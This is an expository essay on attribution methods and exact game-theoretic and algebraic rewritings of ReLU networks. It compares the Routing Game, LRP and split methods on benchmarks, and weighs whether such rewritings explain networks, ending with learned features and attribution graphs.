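Better localisation does not always mean greater faithfulness, even in the small network. In this example, x1 belongs to the object and x2 to the background. At (10, 5), gradient times input gives scores of 190 and −30, so 86 per cent of the absolute score is on the object. The αβ-LRP scores are 248 and −121, so the share is 67 per cent. The two methods get the same pixel-flipping score because x1 is removed first under both. Excitation Backprop reaches 100 per cent by giving x2 a score of 0, although the network uses x2 and setting it to 0 would raise the output from 86 to 116.

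Large classifiers can rely on the background too, for example on water when they recognise a boat. A faithful heatmap would then highlight the water and score lower on localisation. Pixel flipping also has a weakness. An image full of grey pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's response to it may reveal little about how the network handles ordinary images.

### Better localisation at a price

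The table shows the main results for ViT-B/16. LRP-γ gives extra weight to positive contributions, and AttnLRP is a version of LRP for transformers. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by hiding regions of the image.

| Method | Localisation (higher is better) | Pixel flipping (lower is better) | Change under noise (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 1.290 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.565 | 7.50 | 0.897 |
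| LRP-γ | 0.644 | 6.64 | 0.300 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.456 |
| AttnLRP, tuned for faithfulness | 0.629 | 6.12 | 0.416 |
| Routing Game, unmodified | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| Routing Game, tuned for localisation | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.729 |
| Routing Game, tuned for faithfulness | 0.549 | 6.78 | 0.257 |

The tuned Routing Game has the best localisation, 0.711 against 0.644 for the best earlier methods, a statistically significant difference. The unmodified version, the one the theorem covers, reaches only 0.509. The gain therefore comes from the altered settings, which also worsen pixel flipping from 6.97 to 7.48 and raise the change under noise from 0.166 to 0.729. When each method is tuned for faithfulness, AttnLRP does better than the Routing Game on both localisation and pixel flipping.

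Most of the gain comes from the temperature τ, which is 0.4 in the version tuned for localisation. Resetting τ to 1 and leaving the other settings unchanged lowers localisation to 0.461. The tuned version also gives less weight to patches whose attention scores are sensitive to noise. Without that setting, localisation is 0.671, which is still ahead of the earlier methods. The Routing Game holds the attention weights fixed, and localisation falls to 0.624 if ordinary gradients pass through the attention layers instead.

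At τ = 0.4, the players' policies are no longer an equilibrium, so the result supports a useful adjustment to LRP rather than the game's account of the network. The low temperature concentrates the heatmap on a few patches, which helps localisation if they lie on the object. The same experiments suggest that the best temperature for faithfulness is higher. With the other settings tuned for localisation, the pixel-flipping score is 7.64 at τ = 0.3, improves to 6.97 at τ = 0.7 and worsens to 7.42 at τ = 1.

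The amount of tuning also differed between methods. The Routing Game had 672 possible configurations on ViT-B/16, compared with 15 for LRP-γ and 11 for AttnLRP. Choosing the configuration on separate images keeps luck from inflating the test score, but a method with more configurations is still more likely to include one that scores well on the measure.

To check that the Routing Game's settings were not specific to one dataset, Zimmermann and colleagues applied them unchanged to 2,743 test cases from Pascal VOC, another dataset with object masks. They retuned the earlier methods for it. The Routing Game still led on localisation, with 0.459 against 0.413 for the best earlier method. AttnLRP still led on pixel flipping, with 2.31 against 3.06 for the Routing Game.

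The gains are less uniform on the convolutional networks. On VGG-16, the tuned Routing Game scores 0.685, compared with 0.613 for LRP-ε, but the unmodified version already scores 0.619. On ResNet-50, the tuned game leads LRP-γ by only 0.719 to 0.711, and the gain comes mainly from a larger stabiliser, which is a setting of ordinary αβ-LRP. Exact αβ-LRP, with τ = 1 and ε = 1, scores 0.713, about as well as the altered game. LRP rules again have the best pixel-flipping scores on both networks.

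Zimmermann and colleagues tested the Stopping Game's new settings only on VGG-16. The most stable heatmaps of any method tested there came from cautious players who continue with some probability instead of making a fixed choice. These heatmaps changed by 0.278 under noise, compared with 1.212 for the plain gradient. Localisation improved from 0.522 to 0.597, but pixel flipping worsened from 10.96 to 13.32, which means the heatmaps were a poorer guide to the pixels that the network used.

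The scoring rule can also change which method ranks first. In the "pointing game", a heatmap scores a hit if its highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. KernelSHAP led on ViT-B/16 with 96 per cent, but it gives regions of about 1,000 pixels the same score, and the usual rule counts a hit if any of the tied pixels is on the object. When the researchers picked one of the tied pixels at random instead, KernelSHAP fell to 83 per cent, below LRP-γ at 87.

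### What nobody has tested yet

All these experiments use image classifiers. *Playing the Network Backward* mentions language models and the search for circuits as reasons why attribution matters, but it has no experiments on either. It leaves open whether the gains carry over to other kinds of data or help with practical tasks. It also doesn't test whether people understand a network better, or predict its mistakes more accurately, with these heatmaps than with other heatmaps or none.

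The games assign an occupation measure to every hidden neuron, but the case study evaluates only the pixel heatmaps. A more direct test would rank the hidden neurons by this measure, ablate the highest-ranked ones and check whether the output changes more than it does when neurons are ranked by gradients or activations. Researchers could also build a network with a known mechanism and check whether the most probable trajectories follow it.

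## Whether the exact rewriting explains the network

Vlassopoulos presents the game as a way to understand networks that people treat as black boxes. The argument behind this has two premises: the game reproduces the network exactly, and its terms (players, policies, values) are better understood than weights and gates. The conclusion is that the game makes the network easier to understand.

The rewriting is exact for feedforward ReLU networks, but most large models today are transformers. For those, the results in *Playing the Network Backward* are exact only with the attention patterns, the statistics in the normalisation layers and the gates of the GELU, a smooth activation function common in transformers, held fixed. All of these depend on the input. The game describes how signals pass through a transformer given these quantities, but it does not explain why the network attends to one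 word or patch and not another.

The game's terms are better understood than the network's for some readers but not others. Game theorists have proved theorems about values and optimal policies since 1953, and some of these apply to networks. But someone who wants to know why a classifier labelled a photograph "boat" learns little from being told that the player Min continues the game at neuron 4,113.

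Even if we grant both premises, the conclusion doesn't follow, because an exact rewriting in familiar terms can be useless as an explanation. We can also rewrite any ReLU network exactly as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that most people find easier to follow than a stochastic game. By the same argument, the tree would explain the network better than the game does, but the tree for a large network has far more branches than anyone could read. We therefore have to ask what each rewriting makes easy and how large it becomes.

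### Four other exact rewritings

Ovchinnikov (2002), in *Max-Min Representation of Piecewise Linear Functions*, proved that every piecewise-linear function on a closed convex domain is a maximum of minimums of its own affine pieces. For the small network, the formula is

output = max(0, min(7, 5x1 + 10x2 − 158), min(14x1 − 16x2 + 91, 19x1 − 6x2 − 74)).

At (10, 5) the two minimums are −58 and 86, so the output is 86.

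This formula describes a game: Max picks one of the three groups, Min picks a function from that group, and Min pays Max the function's value at the input. The game has no chance moves, discount factors or neurons, and its value equals the network's output at every input. Each group corresponds to a policy of Max in the ReLU net game, and the functions in it correspond to Min's possible replies. The last group belongs to the policy "always continue", which served earlier as a certificate of acceptance. One can read the accepted inputs off the formula, since the output is at least 50 exactly when every function in at least one group is at least 50.

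The difficulty is the formula's length. Ovchinnikov's proof cuts the input space along every line (or hyperplane, with more inputs) where two pieces are equal. In each region, it takes the minimum of all the pieces that are at least as large as the function there. This minimum equals the function in its own region and never exceeds it elsewhere, so the maximum of all the minimums is the function itself. In the small network, the procedure gives 20 regions and so 20 minimums, although three groups are enough. For a large network, one would first have to list all the affine pieces. The ReLU net game avoids this list by nesting its maxima and minima layer by layer. It stays about as large as the network, but the accepted set is no longer easy to read off.

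A different rewriting comes from tropical algebra, in which the "sum" of two numbers is the larger of them and their "product" is their ordinary sum. A tropical polynomial is a maximum of affine functions whose coefficients on the variables are non-negative whole numbers. Zhang, Naitzat and Lim (2018), in *Tropical Geometry of Deep Neural Networks*, proved that ReLU networks with integer weights compute exactly the differences of two tropical polynomials. (Fractions can approximate real weights as closely as one likes, and rescaling turns the fractions into integers.) The small network's output is g − h, where

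g = max(19x1 + 10x2 + 91, 5x1 + 26x2 + 7, 16x2 + 165)
h = max(16x2 + 165, 5x1 + 26x2).

At (10, 5) this gives 331 − 245 = 86.

The advantage here is that functions can be treated as geometric shapes. Each affine function becomes a point whose coordinates are its coefficients, so g becomes the triangle with corners (19, 10), (5, 26) and (0, 16). Adding functions or taking their maximum becomes an operation on these shapes. Known theorems limit how many corners the result can have, which limits the number of linear regions. Zhang and colleagues used this correspondence to show that a deeper network can be exponentially more expressive than a shallow one, and *On the Decision Boundaries of Neural Networks* (2020) applies it to the surfaces where a classifier's prediction changes.

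These formulas also become long. The sum of two maxima with p and q terms can become a single maximum with pq terms, so the sum of 100 two-term maxima could become one with 2^100 terms. Zhang and colleagues show in a corollary that with two inputs, at most 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 of these terms ever attain the maximum. With 100 or more inputs, all 2^100 may attain it.

The max-min formula and the tropical difference are closely related. *Discrete piecewise linear functions* (2008) converts the max-min form into a difference of two concave functions in a few lines. Koutschan, Moser and colleagues (2023), in *Representing Piecewise Linear Functions by Functions with Small Arity*, study another form, a weighted sum of maxima. They prove that with n inputs, no maximum needs more than n + 1 affine functions, and that some functions require n + 1.

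The decision tree tests one neuron at a time. For the small network, it first checks whether 7x1 − 8x2 + 42 is positive, then whether −x1 − 2x2 + 33 is, and then whether the output neuron's pre-activation is. If the first two are positive, the last test is whether 19x1 − 6x2 − 74 is positive. Each leaf holds an affine formula, and the six leaves that inputs can reach correspond to the six activation patterns. Aytekin's *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (2022) gives this construction for networks with piecewise-linear activations. *Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2025) works from single decisions, treating each run of the network as one path through an equivalent tree.

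A tree makes it easy to follow one input, because the input's path has one test per neuron. With N neurons, however, the full tree can have 2^N leaves. The tests are also harder to interpret than those in an ordinary decision tree, such as whether a patient is over 60. Even the first test on an image may combine thousands of pixel values, and passing it has no obvious meaning.

In *Mad Max*, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) write a large class of networks as compositions of affine splines, functions made of affine pieces that fit together. These splines are built by taking maxima of affine functions. The input determines the coefficients of an affine function that gives the network's output, and they interpret these coefficients as a template matched against the input. At (10, 5), the small network's template is (19, −6) with an offset of −74. The division of the input space into regions also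 connects networks to vector quantisation and K-means clustering, methods that represent many data points by a few typical ones. *Max-Affine Spline Insights into Deep Generative Networks* (2020) applies the same geometry to networks that generate data.

Computing a single template takes one backward pass, because the template is the gradient. A full list would need a template for every linear region. Researchers still use the framework. For example, *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses it as background for its analysis.

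| Rewriting | What it makes easy | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min formula | reading off which inputs exceed a threshold | needs all affine pieces; may need very many minimums |
| Difference of tropical polynomials | counting regions, studying boundaries | terms can multiply at each layer |
| Decision tree | following one input through its gates | up to 2^N leaves for N neurons |
| Affine splines | finding the template for one input | the network itself, or one template per region |
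| ReLU net game | comparing alternative gates, bounding the output | two states per neuron or input, plus the cemetery |

Formulas that describe the whole function at once tend to become too long, and the ones that stay small follow the layers of the network. The game also follows the layers and stays small. Gaubert and Vlassopoulos point out that its order-preserving form distinguishes it from the tropical representation.

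### Splitting a network into two increasing parts

In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho also double every neuron and use only non-negative weights, but their rewriting has no players. They start from the identity

max(0, a − b) = max(a, b) − b.

Each neuron carries two numbers whose difference is its ordinary activation, and the weights pass them on as in the Stopping Decomposition. The neuron then replaces the first number with the larger of the two and keeps the second unchanged. When the inputs are nonnegative, the small network's two outputs are exactly the functions g and h above, computed without listing their terms. Both functions are convex, and neither decreases when an input increases.

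The game and the split can give different bounds. Because g and h are increasing, evaluating g at the largest inputs and h at the smallest gives an upper bound on the output. For inputs within 1 of (10, 5), this bound is 360 − 229 = 131, the same as the game's. But when x2 is 5 and x1 lies between 22 and 24, hidden neuron 2 can switch off, and the split gives a range of 309 to 352, while the game gives the exact range, 314 to 347. The split's range is wider because it bounds two large numbers separately before subtracting them, while the game handles both signs of a neuron's pre-activation in one comparison.

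Using the split for explanations required controlling large numbers and the errors they cause. Positive and negative contributions partly cancel in an ordinary network, which keeps activations moderate, but they accumulate separately in the split network. On the image classifier VGG16, numbers in the late layers reached about 10^18, with errors of about 10^9. Zimmermann and Loho scale the numbers down whenever they grow too large, and correct the positive and negative parts so that their difference matches the original activation.

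The gradients of g also grow large, and the correction changes what they mean. If we treat the positive and negative parts of each input as separate variables, the derivatives of g at (10, 5) are 19 and 0 for the two parts of x1, and 10 and 16 for those of x2. (These equal the occupation measures of the Stopping Game at this input.) From each derivative, the method subtracts α times the sum of its pair. Applied once, at the inputs, this gives the positive part of x2 a score of 10 − 26α. At α = 0 the score is the gradient of the exact split, and at α = 0.5 it is −3, half the ordinary gradient of −6. The useful values of α lie between these two, where the score is neither the gradient of the exact split nor half the ordinary gradient.

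Zimmermann and Loho build three attribution methods on these numbers. SplitGrad averages the adjusted gradients over a layer's channels (its separate feature maps). SplitCAM first multiplies these gradients by the activations, as the existing method LayerCAM does with ordinary gradients. SplitLRP runs LRP on the split network. They tested all three on 566 ImageNet-S images, after choosing layers and settings on 50 others. Their pixel-flipping score measures how much the prediction falls, so a higher score is better here. The table shows selected results for VGG16.

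| Method and layer | Localisation (higher is better) | Pointing game (higher is better) | Pixel flipping (higher is better) | Change under noise (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SplitCAM, 12 | 0.651 | 0.912 | 1.794 | 0.389 |
| SplitCAM, 14 | 0.563 | 0.836 | 2.404 | 1.012 |
| SplitCAM, 26 | 0.635 | 0.938 | 1.590 | 0.456 |
| SplitLRP, 26 | 0.588 | 0.871 | 1.473 | 0.282 |
| Guided backpropagation, 2 | 0.632 | 0.883 | 2.302 | 0.571 |
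| LayerCAM, 14 | 0.576 | 0.798 | 2.474 | 2.656 |

The split methods lead on localisation, the pointing game and stability, but with a different configuration each time. LayerCAM leads slightly on pixel flipping. On the smaller ResNet18, SplitCAM scores 0.673 on localisation and LayerCAM 0.664, but the full results in the appendix show an older method, Guided GradCAM, scoring higher than both at 0.742. The split methods took about a third to half a second per image, while LayerCAM and similar methods took a few hundredths of a second or less. The code copies the weights, so a better implementation should be faster.

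The experiments with α are more informative about the value of exactness. For SplitGrad at layer 26 of VGG16, localisation was 0.543 with the ordinary gradient (α = 0.5) and rose to 0.617 at α = 0.35. With the gradient of the exact split (α = 0), it was 0.449, barely above the 0.425 for random scores. Numerical problems may partly explain this, since α = 0 switches the correction off. Still, the gain came from adjusting the rewriting, and the Routing Game likewise localised best with settings that the theorem doesn't cover. The configuration with the best pointing-game score also handles max-pooling in a way that sacrifices both convexity and monotonicity.

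SplitLRP's heatmaps hardly changed in the randomisation test, while the evidence for SplitCAM and SplitGrad is mixed. *Hidden Monotonicity* states that these two respond more strongly than all the baselines. Its table supports this for the structural similarity index but not for the rank correlation of the pixels. One SplitCAM configuration kept a rank correlation of 0.73 with its original heatmap, while input times gradient kept only 0.08.

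Zimmermann and Loho found a clearer meaning in the two parts when they trained networks in this form from the start. They trained small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, each as a difference of two convex networks, and gave the second convex network the image with black and white reversed. On a picture of a 3, the first network's gradient followed the strokes, while the second's marked the gaps that would have to be filled to make an 8 or a 9. This form was slightly more accurate than an unrestricted one for a simple fully connected network (98.58 against 98.39 per cent), but less accurate for a convolutional network (98.17 against 99.19 per cent).

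They could not establish the same separation for the networks they had split after training. In VGG16 the gradients of g and h look very similar, because they differ only by the network's ordinary gradient. The algebra that produced readable parts when it shaped the training produced much less readable ones when the researchers applied it to a finished network. The ReLU net game always works on a finished network, since it takes the weights as they are.

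### What the game adds to the weights

The game contains no information that the weights lack, and multiplying each transition probability by its discount factor, with a minus sign wherever the turn passes, gives back the weights. But working out what the weights imply can take a lot of work, just as finding the prime factors of a large number can, even though its digits determine them. A rewriting is useful if it saves work on a question that someone wants to answer.

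By that standard, rewriting the network as a game has achieved a little. The interval bounds and path sums it gives were already available in other forms. The saddle-point inequalities and policy certificates are more distinctive, because they concern alternatives to what the network did, which a list of activations doesn't suggest. Someone could prove each of these results directly from the weights, but would first need a reason to look for it.

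Game representations have been useful elsewhere in mathematics. Gaubert and Vlassopoulos cite "tug of war", in which two players toss a coin for the right to move a token. Peres, Schramm, Sheffield and Wilson connected this game to a nonlinear differential equation, the infinity Laplace equation. Mathematicians could then prove facts about the equation's solutions by reasoning about how the players should move. The ReLU net game might lead to similar results, for instance through policy iteration. Such results would advance the theory of networks but might not help anyone understand a particular prediction.

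The choice of states is a more serious problem for explaining the network. The game's states are neurons, and in trained networks a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. If a neuron is active for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and Min continues there, we know that the neuron lowers the score along some routes, but not whether it does so because of a cat, a car or some mixture of patterns that has no name. Separating Max's turns from Min's doesn't solve this, because it separates the neuron's effects but not the patterns that activate it.

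The game is also as large as the network. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, VGG16 has about 13.6 million ReLU neurons, so its game has about 27 million states. A reader needs a summary, which the game doesn't provide. An occupation measure can rank the states, but after any cut-off the remaining parts no longer add up exactly to the output.

Ovchinnikov's formula gives the small network a two-move game with the same value as the ReLU net game but no hidden neurons. The Stopping Game and the Routing Game fit the same network with other payoffs. Equality with the output doesn't show which of these games describes how the network works, and *Playing the Network Backward* acknowledges this about its own games. The ReLU net game has one advantage over the two-move game, which is that its states match parts of the network that researchers can switch off or measure. However, the saddle-point inequalities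 don't predict the result of switching off a neuron.

Unifying attribution methods is a better argument for the framework. It puts the gradient and αβ-LRP in the same terms, so a user can see what choosing between them assumes about how the game's next state is selected. The games also suggest new settings, such as caution about noisy neurons, that someone working with the formulas alone might not have tried, though in the experiments better localisation came with lower faithfulness. These are good reasons to use the games as a source of methods, but they don't show that a network represents anything like a player or an aim, because a method can work even if the theory that led to it is wrong.

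### Learned features and attribution graphs

In much interpretability research in 2025 and 2026, researchers begin by replacing a network's neurons with other units. They usually assume that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each concept is spread over many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts. They therefore train a second network to reproduce a layer's activity or computation, using far more units than the layer has, with only a few active at once. These units, called "features", often respond to one recognisable thing, such as a city or a grammatical role.

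In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used such features to draw attribution graphs for language models. They replaced a model's feedforward layers with learned features, held the attention patterns fixed for the prompt, and added error terms for whatever the features failed to reproduce. They then calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others and removed the weak connections. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph had a route from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". To test this route, they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones inside the original model, and the answer changed to Sacramento.

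This method gives up much of the game's exactness. Without the error terms, the features only approximate the original model. In a test on an 18-layer model, the replacement predicted the same next word or word fragment as the original for only about half of the prompts. With the error terms, the calculation matches the original on the given prompt, so it is also an exact rewriting, at least until the pruning. But the error terms have no interpretation. The graph is readable because its main units have names and because the researchers checked a prediction about what would happen if they changed one.

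The two approaches share some mathematics. An edge in an attribution graph is one feature's activation times the weight that connects it to the next, and LRP uses the same product as its contribution. Attribution graphs also hold the attention patterns fixed, as *Playing the Network Backward* does with transformers. The paper cites recent practical uses of attribution, including a 2025 study that identified the attention heads language models use to retrieve information, and a 2026 study that steered a model's output towards its instructions or evidence. In both studies, the researchers start from a question about the model's behaviour and use attribution as one tool for answering it.

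Changing how a model is trained can also produce readable units. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so that each neuron had few connections, and found compact circuits for simple tasks. As with the MNIST networks in *Hidden Monotonicity*, the readable structure came from how the researchers built the model.

It may be possible to play the game on learned features instead of neurons, though this is an inference from the two lines of work and neither has tested it. Each feature would have a Max state and a Min state, the weights between features would supply the probabilities and discount factors, and the error terms would enter as extra rewards. A play might pass from "Austin" to "Texas" with Max to move, or reach a feature for another city with Min to move. The players' turns would separate the routes by which "Texas" supports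 the answer from those by which it opposes it, whereas the edges of an attribution graph show this only one step at a time.

Even on a single prompt, the features in *Circuit Tracing* pose an obstacle because they use a "JumpReLU", which outputs z if z exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose the small network's hidden neuron 2 had a threshold of 15. At (10, 5) its pre-activation is 13, so it would output 0 and the network would output 151. Min would prefer to continue and lower the output to 86, so the network's gates would no longer be Min's best choices and the saddle-point guarantee would fail. Giving Min a penalty of 15 for continuing doesn't solve this, because a neuron with a pre-activation of 20 would then have a value of 5 instead of 20. No choice of rewards can work in a game of this kind, because the game's value changes continuously with the terminal rewards, while a JumpReLU's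 output jumps at its threshold.

Features with an ordinary ReLU would avoid the problem, provided that the attention patterns stay fixed. Researchers could then test whether the game adds anything to the graph. In the simplest case, where every route from the output to a feature gives the turn to the same player, the game predicts whether switching the feature off raises or lowers the output. They could compare those predictions with experiments on the original model, where the error terms and attention patterns can change.
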